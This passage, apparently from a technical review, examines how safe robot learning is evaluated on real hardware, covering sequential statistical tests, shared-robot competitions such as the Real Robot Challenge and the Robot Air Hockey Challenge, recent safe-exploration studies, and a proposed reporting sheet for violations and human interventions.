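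The two methods should also take turns on the same robot. Suppose wear lowers the return by 2 points with each run. If method A takes the first five runs and B the next five, wear alone makes B's average return 10 points lower than A's. In the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A, B, the gap is only 0.4 points. A coin toss should decide which method is A.

Adding runs because a result is close makes an ordinary test's stated error rate wrong. If a lab tests at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14 per cent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe a test called STEP that accounts for such repeated checks. It compares two policies on success or failure, up to a maximum number of trials set in advance, and needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials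 than earlier sequential tests.

A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts graded results between 0 and 1. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by:

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

The stake ξ is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier trials. If the stake is fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and one in which only the old policy succeeds halves it. The lab declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 20. Eight trials in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lab checks.

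On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and graded scores distinguished policies faster than success-or-failure results did. For the arm, an attempt without contact could score 1, with the score falling to 0 at a peak force of 100 newtons. The method suits test attempts much better than training runs. At a stake of 0.5, five pairs of training runs can raise the evidence only to 7.6, even if the new method wins all five.

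Comparing more methods raises the risk of a false alarm, which is finding a difference between two methods that perform equally well. Four methods make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if no methods differ. The usual remedy divides the 5 per cent equally among the pairs, so each comparison needs stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each settled pair's share to the pairs still undecided and directs new trials accordingly. It took up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than other rigorous statistical methods, and a lab using it can stop at any time with a partial ranking.

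With so few runs, a lab should word its conclusions to match the count.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Five training runs, no broken gripper | The chance of a breakage per run is probably below 45%. |
| Three runs each, all of A's better than all of B's | A did better in these runs, which could be luck. |
| Five runs each, all of A's better than all of B's | A is probably better on this robot and this task. |
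| 300 clean attempts by one frozen policy | This policy probably fails in fewer than 1% of attempts under the tested conditions. |

The lab should also plot every run separately, including runs that ended early, since five dots take no more space than an average with an error bar. If the gripper breaks in one of five runs, and the lab repairs it, repeats the run and publishes only the five clean ones, readers will calculate an upper bound of 45 per cent on the chance of breakage. The full record is one breakage in six runs, which gives an upper bound of 58 per cent.

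## Testing on robots shared between labs

Few labs have the hundreds of robot hours that a careful hardware comparison takes, and a lab with a different arm cannot repeat someone else's experiment exactly. Several research groups therefore let outsiders submit code over the internet, run it on their robots, and send back the results. The competitions in the table come closest to a shared hardware test of safe learning, but none ranked teams by the harm their robots did while learning.

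| Competition | Robot | Could teams learn on the robot? | Did violations affect the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Robot Challenge, 2020 and 2021 | three-fingered hand | yes | no |
| Real Robot Challenge, 2022 | the same | no, only from recorded data | no |
| Safe Robot Learning Competition, 2022 | small quadrotor | yes, between control steps and between flights | yes, in the last episode of each level |
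| Robot Air Hockey Challenge, 2023 | two industrial arms | no | yes, in simulation |

### Inside the TriFinger cluster

The Real Robot Challenge used eight identical robots, called TriFingers, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, *Real Robot Challenge*, 2021). Each has three fingers with three motors apiece, mounted over a round arena that holds a cube or another small object. A program can send motor torques or target joint angles up to a thousand times a second. It receives the joint angles, speeds and torques, a force reading from each fingertip, images from three cameras, and an estimate of where the object is.

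In 2020 and 2021, a team worked through this cycle:

1. Test the code in a simulator that has the same interface as the robot.
2. Submit the code to a queue, which sends it to a randomly chosen robot.
3. Wait while a supervising program starts the robot, monitors the run and records every command and sensor reading.
4. Download the recording.
5. Use the data to improve the policy, then submit again.

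A script can repeat the cycle without human help, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn directly on the robots. To rank the teams, the organisers ran each team's code on several robots with the same set of goals and averaged the scores.

The robots run unattended around the clock, so the organisers had to plan for programs that might do anything. The table combines limits from the Real Robot Challenge's *About the Robot Platform* with later details from *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) and *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023).

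| Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Torque limit | caps every joint at 0.396 newton-metres |
| Position limit | moves an out-of-range target to the limit, pushes a stray joint back, and stops the robot with an error if the joint goes much too far |
| Velocity damping | slows fast movements |
| Bowl-shaped arena | keeps the cube within reach of the fingers |
| Routine between runs | tests the robot and moves the cube back into place |

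With these measures, Bauer and colleagues report almost no hardware or software failures in hundreds of hours of unsupervised operation. In *TriFinger*, Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020) had already used the original version of the robot for deep reinforcement learning from scratch, so the design can withstand a learner's early mistakes. Researchers can still apply to use the robots now that the competition is over, by sending a short proposal, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The TriFinger Robots*.

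### Three years of the Real Robot Challenge

In 2020, teams had to move an object to a target. They first qualified in simulation, then worked with a 65-millimetre cube on the real robots, and finally with a long, thin block that is harder to grip. The goals came in four levels: push the object to a spot on the floor, lift it to a fixed point, lift it to a random point, and match a random position and orientation. For the first three levels, the error at each step was:

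error = ½ × (horizontal distance ÷ 0.39 + height difference ÷ 0.1), with distances in metres

The reward at each step was the negative of the error. If a cube stays 3.9 centimetres to one side of its target and 1 centimetre too low, the error is 0.1 at every step, and a two-minute attempt of 120,000 steps scores −12,000. The organisers multiplied the average score at each level by the level's number and added the results, so the hardest level counted four times as much as the easiest.

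This formula does not include force, speed or wear, so a finger that rams the cube gets the same score as one that nudges it if the cube follows the same path.

Seven teams qualified for the real robots. The team ardentstork won with both objects, scoring −124,221 with the cube and −139,394 with the block. The winning teams relied on hand-written programs that switched between prepared movements, such as pushing and lifting, though the rules did not require this. Cyber Valley's announcement, *From picking up a cube to writing with a pen*, promised each team more than 100 robot hours and no restrictions on algorithms, but the seven teams used only about 250 hours in total, an average of 36 each.

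In 2021, the cube's target moved every ten seconds after an initial 30 seconds. The team thriftysnipe won using reinforcement learning with very little built-in knowledge of the task. Its median score was −11,586, against −14,714 for decimalswift, which used a more traditional controller. Bauer and colleagues observed that decimalswift's controller rarely dropped the cube but moved slowly, while the learned policy dropped it more often but recovered quickly and moved very fast. They note that an engineer would probably not have designed such a policy.

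When thriftysnipe dropped the cube, the team lost only the time needed to pick it up again. If the cube had been a glass, or if each drop had counted as a violation, decimalswift would probably have deserved to win. The second task that year, arranging 25 dice in a pattern, did not distinguish the teams because none of them solved it.

The 2022 edition ruled out learning by trial and error on the robots. Gürtler and colleagues gave teams recordings of two tasks, pushing a cube and lifting it to a target position and orientation. Each task had two datasets. One came from an expert policy, and the other came half from the expert and half from a weak policy, an early version of the expert with noise added to its actions. Teams had to learn a separate policy from each dataset and could not train on anything else. To enforce this, the organisers withheld the sensor data from test runs and returned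 only scores, statistics and video.

Each job lasted about four minutes and contained nine pushing attempts or six lifting attempts. The table shows how often the policies succeeded in the final evaluation.

| | Push, expert data | Push, mixed data | Lift, expert data | Lift, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that recorded the data | 92% | 51% | 66% | 40% |
| excludedrice (1st) | 82% | 83% | 48% | 46% |
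| decimalcurlew (2nd) | 80% | 71% | 28% | 13% |

The winners trained a classifier to pick out the expert half of the mixed data and then copied the expert's actions. The ranking again used accumulated reward, with the quality of the written report as a tie-breaker. A run that failed outright scored zero. This is the closest the rules come to a safety penalty, but a software fault would score the same as a dangerous movement.

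A method that learns from recordings causes no harm during its own training, but a robot still has to make the recordings. Here the organisers ran the expert and weak policies for a total of 72 hours on six of the robots. A comparison that includes such a method should count the violations in its dataset, just like those from pre-training a safety filter.

Learning in simulation also avoids exploration on the robot. In *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (2021), Allshire, Mittal and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to move a cube to a chosen position and orientation. The policy succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts on a remote robot in Tübingen. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which presents the simulator they used, reports a mean success rate of 55 per cent for the same kind of transfer. The two figures may come from different policies or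 use different definitions of success. Neither measures safety during learning, since both describe a finished policy.

The recordings from 2020 contain more evidence about safety than the scores do. The public dataset includes every command and sensor reading from 10,278 attempts, so anyone could choose a limit on joint speed and count how often each program exceeded it. This count would still be an imperfect test of exploration, because the dataset mixes learning runs with debugging and weekly evaluations.

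### A drone race with a safety rule

The Safe Robot Learning Competition at the 2022 IROS robotics conference included safety in its ranking. The Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* lists 36 registered teams, nine of which took part in the final phase. Their programs had to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, through a series of gates and stop it at a target. Teams developed their code in safe-control-gym, and the organisers then ran the finalists' code on real drones in Toronto.

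| Level | What the program had to cope with |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing unknown |
| 1 | an unknown mass and inertia |
| 2 | the same, plus displaced gates and obstacles |
| 3 | the same, with new values in every episode |
| Hardware | a real drone, with displaced gates and obstacles |

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which a program received a gate's exact position only when the drone came within half a metre of it. A flight counted as a success only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations, such as leaving the flight area. At each level, the organisers ranked successful programs by flight time and, separately, by efficiency, measured as the flight time over all episodes plus the computing time spent on learning. The top three in each ranking received 20, 10 and 5 points.

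This safety rule is strict, but it applied only to the last episode of each level. Under the published scoring, a program could crash in every earlier episode and still earn full points for safety. The announcement had promised something closer to a test of safe exploration, with checks for violations "during both the learning stage and the test stage". Crashing might even have improved the efficiency score of a program that eventually succeeded, by reducing its flight time. In one team's own tests, the simulator ended an episode at the first collision. If the official runs did the same, a crash would have used less flight time than a full lap.

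Adding up the published points across the five levels shows how much the efficiency ranking mattered.

| Team | Safety and speed | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 (Singapore) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie (Argentina) | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC (China) | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H2 won overall with the best result on the real drone, although it had the fewest points of the three for safety and speed. Its program, which did no learning, planned a smooth curve through the gates, added detours around obstacles, and replanned the next stretch when a gate's true position became known. If the drone fell behind the planned path, the program slowed the plan down until the drone caught up. A flight on the real drone took about 11 seconds.

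Ekuflie planned a near-optimal path and used model predictive control to follow it. Its calculations were too slow for the real drone, whose flights lasted about 21 seconds. Of the three, only USTC described a learned component, a neural network that estimated the error in the drone's assumed mass from its movements. USTC's controller also ran too slowly on the real system and lagged a few seconds behind its simulated flights. The organisers had measured computing time but not limited it, and they planned to add a limit.

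In a survey afterwards, participants rated the competition's relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5, to safety at 3.4 and to learning at 3.1. One complained, rightly it seems, that the scoring would penalise a program for spending time on learning. Learning time is a real drawback, but a contest that penalises it also needs tasks that a careful planner cannot solve without learning. Otherwise the best strategy is to skip learning, and the results provide little evidence of how safely learning methods explore.

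*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers later reused the system in two university courses. In Toronto in 2023, eight teams of master's students had two weeks to write a planner in simulation. The instructors announced the order of the gates on race day and gave each team three attempts. All eight teams completed the race course. When the organisers flew five teams' programs five times each, the real drones deviated from the simulated path by about 9 centimetres on average, and the largest deviation in each flight averaged about 31 centimetres.

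Those averages don't show that the gap between simulation and reality grew as students tried to fly the drones faster and closer to their limits. Drones crashed on aggressive paths that had passed every check in simulation. The course also ranked teams by their fastest safe time, so a team that crashed twice and then finished could beat one that finished all three attempts more slowly. That is reasonable for a race, but a safety comparison should report all three attempts.

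The Technical University of Munich has run the course twice since 2023. Ten teams raced in simulation for the first half of the term, with results on a public leaderboard, and could practise on real drones in the second half. A record of the crashes in those practice sessions would be more useful for studying safe exploration than the results of the final race.

### Penalty points in air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference had the most detailed safety scoring of these competitions. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, describe a table with a Kuka industrial arm at each end, each holding a mallet. Teams trained controllers in an ordinary simulator. The organisers tested them in a modified one, with sensor noise, lost tracking and an inaccurate model of the arm, as a stand-in for the real robot. Each ten-second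 episode could add penalty points:

| Breach during an episode | Points |
|---|---|
| The mallet leaves the table area or its permitted height | 3 |
| A joint passes its position limit | 2 |
| A joint passes its speed limit | 1 |
| The controller takes too long to choose an action | 0.5–2 |

In the qualifying stage, each controller played 1,000 episodes of each of three exercises: scoring a goal, stopping a shot and bringing the puck under control. The organisers classed controllers with up to 500 penalty points as deployable, those with up to 1,500 as improvable, and the rest as non-deployable. Deployable teams ranked above improvable ones, and performance decided the order within each class. The published penalty totals match each team's worst exercise, so low penalties in one exercise did not offset high penalties in another.

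The team RL3_polimi had the third-highest performance score, 41.0, but its 920 penalty points put it in the improvable class. Under the rule, it therefore finished below a competitor with a score of 9.5 and no penalty points. Liu and colleagues found that RL3_polimi's controllers were very sensitive to conditions that differed from those in training. They conclude that penalties during training can keep a robot safe in familiar situations but may fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

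A controller could breach the limits often and still be labelled "deployable", however. Each breach counted for three points, so a controller could send the mallet out of its permitted area in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still qualify. The points also did not depend on how long a breach lasted or how far the arm went past the limit.

In the tournament, controllers played 15-minute matches, with the penalty limits scaled to 45 points for "deployable" and 135 for "improvable". The results fit a looser rule than the one for qualifying. A controller with more than 135 points lost to any opponent below that mark, regardless of goals scored. Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy by 52 goals to 2 but lost the match because it had 238.5 penalty points. Improvable controllers could still beat deployable ones. The winning team, AiRLIHockey, won all 11 of its tournament matches but had 54 to 78 penalty points in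 each, too many to count as deployable.

AiRLIHockey relied mostly on planning and model predictive control, and used learning to predict the puck's motion and to choose shots quickly. SpaceR, which finished second, used reinforcement learning to train a single policy for the whole game. The penalty rules covered only the tests, so SpaceR's violations during training did not affect its result.

The top three controllers then ran on the real arms, but this stage did not count towards the result. All three performed considerably worse than in simulation. The real system had a delay of about 40 milliseconds, so a movement that was harmless in simulation could be unsafe on the arms. The organisers tuned the controllers by hand and put a safety layer between them and the arms. This layer checked each action for collisions with the table, corrected the mallet's height, and interrupted play to reset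 a robot whose mallet had flipped over. A gas spring and a foam core in the mallet absorbed some of the force.

With this help, the robots played two complete games. Liu and colleagues say that their modified simulator closely predicts real performance, but two games between hand-tuned controllers are weak evidence for that, especially as every team did much worse on the real table. The retrospective also doesn't report how often the safety layer changed each team's actions. Those counts would have shown whether a low penalty in simulation led to fewer dangerous commands on the real robot, as the score was meant to indicate.

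### Remote evaluation services in 2025 and 2026

Newer services mostly test large, general-purpose policies that are already trained. In *RoboArena* (2025), labs with the same model of robot arm run each other's policies. An evaluator compares two policies on a task without knowing which is which, and the service turns these preferences into a ranking. Each comparison gives the evaluator a credit toward tests of their own policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that seven institutions tested seven policies in more than 600 attempts. RoboArena's several safety layers, beginning with a check that a new policy uses the right input and output formats, are there to protect the hardware.

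*AutoEval* (2025) removes most of the human work. Its software detects success, resets the scene, keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace, and restarts motors that fail, for example after a collision. People had to step in only about three times in 24 hours. That figure is useful for anyone building a similar system, but it covers the whole facility. Researchers can compare how many interventions different policies cause only if the service reports them for each policy.

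Two other services test policies at central sites. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an online system for large-scale tests. GigaAI instructs entrants to try their policy against a mock server before submitting it for a run on a real robot. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports success rates and scores for ten policies, with 180 real-robot attempts per policy across 18 tasks. Each policy had only one training seed per type of robot, which is too few to compare the methods that produced them.

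None of these services appears to rank policies by safety events or to let a policy learn by trial and error on the shared robots. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, likewise describes RoboArena, RoboChallenge and RoboDojo as tests of performance and puts Safety-Gymnasium and other tests of safety constraints in a separate group. One of the two tracks in *RoboColosseum* (2026) allows controlled training for a specific task before the test, which is slightly closer to learning but still different from exploring on the robot.

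The AI Olympics with RealAIGym is a smaller competition in which teams must swing a double pendulum upright and balance it. The pendulum has two linked rods and a motor at only one joint. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2026), which describes an entry for the 2026 edition, says that teams developed their controllers directly on remote hardware, with limited access and without knowing the system's parameters. The pendulum's hardware and software designs are open, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025), so other labs can build copies. This format would suit a test of safe exploration well if the organisers also published every breach of a speed or torque limit during each team's practice.

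### Identical robots and their drawbacks

The main advantage of a shared robot is that labs use the same machine, task and definition of a violation. They also get the same protection, which can hide the differences that a safety comparison is meant to measure. Suppose one learner on a TriFinger never commands more than 0.3 newton-metres of torque, while another commands 2 newton-metres in half of its steps. The robot caps the torque applied to each joint at 0.396 newton-metres, so both learners may finish with the fingers undamaged. Without the cap, the second learner might have broken something within minutes.

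The TriFinger's logs can show this difference. The Real Robot Challenge's *Robot Interface* explains that users can read both the action they requested and the action the robot applied after the safety checks. A lab could count each step in which a check changed the requested action as a violation. It should count torque, position and speed corrections separately, because velocity damping probably alters many ordinary movements slightly. It should also record the size of each correction.

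A lab can also set stricter limits than the robot's own. With a limit of 0.2 newton-metres, for example, every step with a torque between 0.2 and 0.396 would be a violation that the hardware can survive. Even a method that often exceeds the limit can then run to the end and have all its violations counted, whereas an unprotected robot would break partway through. The count measures how well a learner stays within a limit, but not how much damage it would do to a more fragile machine.

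Limited access time is a harder problem. At 100 decisions a second, one of Safety Gym's standard runs of 10 million steps would take 28 hours. Four methods with five seeds each would need 556 hours, more than twice what all seven teams used in 2020. Eight robots running only this study could finish it in about three days, but the 2022 system accepted only one job at a time from each team. Under that rule, the study would take more than three weeks of continuous running. Shared robots are therefore better suited to methods that learn within an hour or two, or to fine-tuning a policy trained in simulation.

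Robots of the same design differ slightly, and the 2022 winners warned that friction and finger dimensions can vary because of manufacturing errors. Random assignment works well for testing a finished policy, because no team can benefit from a favourable robot for long. It is less suitable for learning, because training may start on one robot and continue on another, and the change could itself cause violations. In a learning study, each run should stay on one robot, and every method should have the same number of runs on each robot.

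Results from one type of robot may also not carry over to others. A TriFinger cannot fall over, and its worst ordinary mistake is to drop a cube. A quadrotor's mistakes tend to end the flight, so a method that learns well from many small errors on the TriFinger could be useless on a quadrotor. *RoboColosseum* covers four types of robot, including a humanoid and a two-armed system, and standardizes the sensor readings and commands for each type across its sites. Recording emergency stops and overridden commands for each policy would be a fairly small addition and would show whether a policy that rarely causes them on one type of robot also rarely causes them on the others.

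## Reporting learning on a lab's own robot

A lab that trains on its own robot chooses the task, the protective limits and the definition of a violation. Another lab can use the results only if the paper records those choices, but many papers omit even simpler facts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that 89 of 113 papers reported an experiment on a physical robot. Nineteen of those 89 did not report how many times the experiment was run.

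Three 2026 studies in which robots explored on hardware are mostly more careful than that, but nobody could rank their methods for safety from the published figures.

### A race car, a gripper and some Pringles cans

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a spot behind three tyres. The car starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, and picks an action 60 times a second. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes that action and then follows the prior. If the total reaches the limit, the car follows the prior instead. With a limit of 15, for example, a car that has incurred a cost of 6 may not take an action with an estimated future cost of 10, because the total would be 16.

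The cost at each step is the car's kinetic energy if it is touching a tyre, plus 1 if it is outside the arena. Hitting a tyre at twice the speed therefore quadruples the energy term, which is a sensible way to include severity. But the formula adds an energy to a count of steps, so changing the unit of energy would change how much hitting a tyre matters relative to leaving the arena.

Wendl and colleagues first took the prior from a simulator. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. They then repeated the experiment with a prior learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

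A car can hit a tyre and still keep its average cost within the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, followed the same set-up and chose a limit of 15 to allow minor contact. They also ran a baseline on the physical car, which Wendl and colleagues do not report doing. Their method requires several predictions of the cost to stay under the limit, while the baseline checks only the average prediction. Over three runs of 75 episodes each, the baseline had higher costs during training. The two teams' methods were compared with each other only in simulation, although both teams had driven the same kind of car around tyres.

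Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Franka arm, a common research robot, to pick up a block, open a drawer, and insert an object into a slot that eventually rotates. Their method, TIGER, starts with 10 to 50 demonstrations recorded while a person steered the arm. A policy that imitates them predicts where the gripper should go next, and the learner earns a small extra reward for moving there. A violation, which ends the episode, occurs when the gripper stays outside a safety box for several steps in a row or when the arm's controller fails.

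Each method had two training runs per task. TIGER learned the first two tasks in about 8,000 and 7,000 steps, compared with roughly 12,000 for the baselines, and pretraining on the demonstrations reduced its early violations. The violation counts for two baselines, IBRL and DSRL, are harder to interpret. Asayesh and colleagues attribute IBRL's low early count partly to the fact that it was slow to engage with the task, while DSRL had few violations because it inherited cautious behaviour from the demonstrations. The violation chart omits the rotating slot, the hardest task, which took about three hours per run.

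In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had another Franka arm push past Pringles cans to reach the far side of a table. The cans looked alike but held different amounts of rock and foam, so they reacted differently to a push. The robot learned as it went, using a Gaussian process to predict how far a can would tip based on the tool's position relative to the can. It looked for moves that seemed safe even under a pessimistic prediction. A violation was a tilt past a threshold, about 18 degrees in the simulated version.

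The arm got through an easy and a hard arrangement of cans without a violation, while a baseline that drove straight to the goal knocked cans over. Shinde and colleagues do not say how many times they ran either method, and a baseline that ignores safety is easy to beat. Their simulations are better evidence. Over 55 trials, an existing safe exploration method, adapted to moving objects, had a violation rate of 51 per cent. The new method's rate was 0 or 4 per cent, depending on the level of randomness assumed.

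| | Wendl and colleagues | Asayesh and colleagues | Shinde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | race car | Franka arm with gripper | Franka arm with spatula |
| Violation | collision energy, plus steps outside the arena | gripper outside a box for several steps, or controller failure | can tilted past a threshold |
| Sensor | motion capture | the arm's own position estimate | Kinect camera and printed markers |
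| Runs on the robot | five for each prior | two per method and task | not reported |
| Baseline on the robot | not reported | several other learners | straight-line motion |
| Robot time | not reported for learning | about 3 hours per run for one task | not reported |
| Safety result | average cost within the limit | violations for two of three tasks | no violations in two arrangements |
| Starting help | policy from a simulator or recorded driving | 10–50 demonstrations | safe starting area, tuned model settings |
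| Protection while learning | switch to the prior | box that ends the episode | pessimistic predictions |
| Resets by people | not reported | people replaced the block and closed the drawer | not reported |
| Emergency stops by people | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The last row is the most awkward gap. Readers cannot tell whether nobody ever stopped these robots or whether nobody wrote it down.

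### When a limit ends the episode

Ending an episode at the edge of a safety box limits the harm from a single mistake, but it can also raise the number of violations. Suppose the peg-insertion arm always leaves its box after 50 steps and stays outside, and the lab trains it for 10,000 steps, with up to 1,000 steps per episode.

| | No cutoff | Cutoff after 5 steps outside |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | about 180 |
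| Times the arm leaves the box | 10 | about 180 |
| Steps outside the box | 9,500 | about 900 |

The cutoff makes the same behaviour produce 18 times as many violations if the lab counts exits, but less than a tenth as many if it counts steps. Two labs with equally bad policies could each claim to have the safer one. Asayesh and colleagues avoid this problem within their own study by applying the same box and reset rule to every method. Another lab could not reproduce their count exactly, though, because the paper says "several" steps without giving a number.

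They publish the dimensions of each box, so others can check what it protects. In the block-picking task, the gripper may go 90 centimetres below its starting point, compared with 21 in the drawer task and 10 in the insertion task. Unless the arm starts very high or the figure is a typo, the gripper would hit the table long before reaching the bottom of the box. Pressing hard on the table would then count as a violation only if the controller failed.

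### When a person steps in

If an operator stops the arm before an impact, the violation count depends on the operator as well as the method. Ignoring these stops therefore favours labs with attentive operators.

Treating every stop as a violation would also be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. Such a takeover may save time without preventing any harm.

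The number of interventions also depends on the rule for asking for help. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) logged every attempt by a robot that practised retrieving and placing objects. Under one rule, the robot needed 5 interventions in 31 minutes, or 0.14 per success. A second rule also capped retries, and the robot then needed 6 interventions in 20 minutes, or 0.29 per success. But the cap triggered three of those six. Without them, the rate is again 0.14 per success, so the doubling is not evidence that the robot behaved worse.

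Labs can make interventions more consistent by writing the rule down. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives its operator a procedure:

1. Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until the episode times out.
3. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

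The procedure applies within safety boundaries, and according to the paper, operators cannot follow it strictly. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) also kept its intervention rule fixed and used a single operator, who knew which method was running. A fixed rule helps, but an operator who expects one method to fail may still intervene sooner when it is running.

Papers also measure human intervention in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. *UniIntervene++* (2026) counts the steps under human control, whereas *Practice Is Not Free* counts separate interventions. On an arm that acts 100 times a second, a two-second takeover counts as 200 steps by the first measure and one intervention by the second.

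An earlier version of that system, *UniIntervene* (2026), cut human interventions by 57 per cent compared with HIL-SERL, an established method of learning with human corrections. This saves labour, but it does not show that the robot needed less help overall, because the system uses software to intervene in the person's place. A safety comparison should count these automatic takeovers too.

### When a filter steps in

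A low violation count may also depend on how good a safety filter is, as a simulation study shows. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained the same learner, SAC, behind two filters in Safety-Gymnasium. Both filters can override the learner with a fallback policy that tries to keep a simulated car safe, but they use different checks:

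- The value-based filter asks a neural network whether the situation is safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car can then reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

The rollout-based filter had no violations over five runs on each of two tasks. The value-based filter had some because the network's estimates contain errors, but it had fewer than either baseline without a filter. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the filter.

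Even the zero result might not carry over to hardware. The rollout-based filter could forecast the car's motion accurately because the car was simulated. On a physical robot, its forecasts would contain errors, and it could let some unsafe actions through.

Oh and colleagues also prove that filtering need not lower the best achievable return. The proof assumes a filter that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, and it applies to the learner and filter together. If a lab removes the filter after training, the remaining policy may never have learned to avoid the walls. A lab should therefore report how often the filter changed an action and whether the filter was on during the final test.

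### A one-page report sheet

The sheet below has ten fields. The middle column fills them in for an invented study in which the peg-insertion arm trained five times.

| Field | Invented entry | Comparison that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and protective limits | arm and gripper model; torque caps; automatic stop at 100 newtons | learners with different hardware protection |
| Violation definitions, thresholds and sensors | wrist force above 20 newtons or joint speed above 1 radian per second, checked 100 times a second; each unbroken breach counts once | any two violation counts |
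| Prior data and models | 20 demonstrations, with 3 violations during recording; no simulator | a method with a head start against one without |
| Tuning on the robot | 6 short runs, 2 hours, 11 violations, all outside the totals below | the full harm of getting each method to work |
| Hours and steps | 20 hours including resets; about 2.4 million steps | violation rates |
| Violations by type and time | 66 force and 6 speed; 65 of the 72 in the first 90 minutes of a run; highest force 83 newtons | early mistakes against persistent ones, and light contacts against heavy ones |
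| Interventions and resets | 30 human stops: 18 before an expected impact, 12 because the arm was stuck; 9 resets by hand | a supervised robot against an unsupervised one |
| Budget and curve | 20 violations or 4.5 hours per run; average return 61 after 5 violations and 70 at the end | returns at equal harm |
| All runs, including abandoned ones | five started; four lasted 4.5 hours and one used up its budget after 2 hours; 20, 17, 14, 12 and 9 violations | typical results, and the chance of a bad run |
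| Raw logs | forces, joint readings, commands, overrides and stops at every step, with the code version | results under another lab's definition |

The lab would probably lead with 72 violations in 20 hours, or 3.6 per hour. Adding all 30 human stops gives 102 events, or 5.1 per hour. Adding only the 18 stops before an expected impact gives 90, or 4.5 per hour. A rival method with 4.2 violations per hour and no human stops would look worse than the lab's method on the first count and better on the other two.

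None of these figures is the rate the arm would have had without a supervisor. The operator may have misjudged some of the 18 impacts. One missed stop could also have led to several violations or a broken gripper, so even 5.1 is not an upper bound. The lab should publish 3.6 and 5.1 together, with the reasons for the stops, so readers can see how much the result depends on the operator.

The hours are ambiguous too. A 20-second reset follows each 10-second attempt, so the arm moved for only about 6.7 of the 20 hours. A lab that pauses its clock during resets would report 10.8 violations per hour for the same runs. The tuning runs and demonstrations bring the total to 86 violations.

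Where nothing happened, the lab should write "none" or "0". A blank could mean that nobody kept a record.

### What existing guidance already covers

Several of these fields extend existing advice for testing finished policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing detailed success criteria in advance, matching the starting conditions between policies, and alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running. It also recommends reporting the number of trials, describing the failures, and releasing the recordings.

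Their examples show why such details matter. Three of the authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success. In another case, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions, then failed all 8 trials from the same positions after the team reorganised the lab. A lab that trains one method before such a change and another after it could easily mistake the room's effect for a difference between the algorithms.

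Kress-Gazit and colleagues also write some criteria as formulas that a computer can check. One rule requires a robot's hand to be above a certain height whenever its contact sensor reads above 100. The software reports whether the robot met the rule and by what margin. For the peg-insertion arm, the rule could be that wrist force always stays below 20 newtons. A peak of 18 newtons would then have a margin of 2, and a peak of 26 a margin of −6. This would define a violation and record its severity.

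The guidance does not cover harm during learning. It suggests asking after each trial whether the robot collided with anything, and one pancake-flipping policy had collisions in 2 of 17 trials. But the sample report does not count collisions with other items as failures. The sheet therefore has separate entries for training violations, human stops and time spent tuning on the robot.

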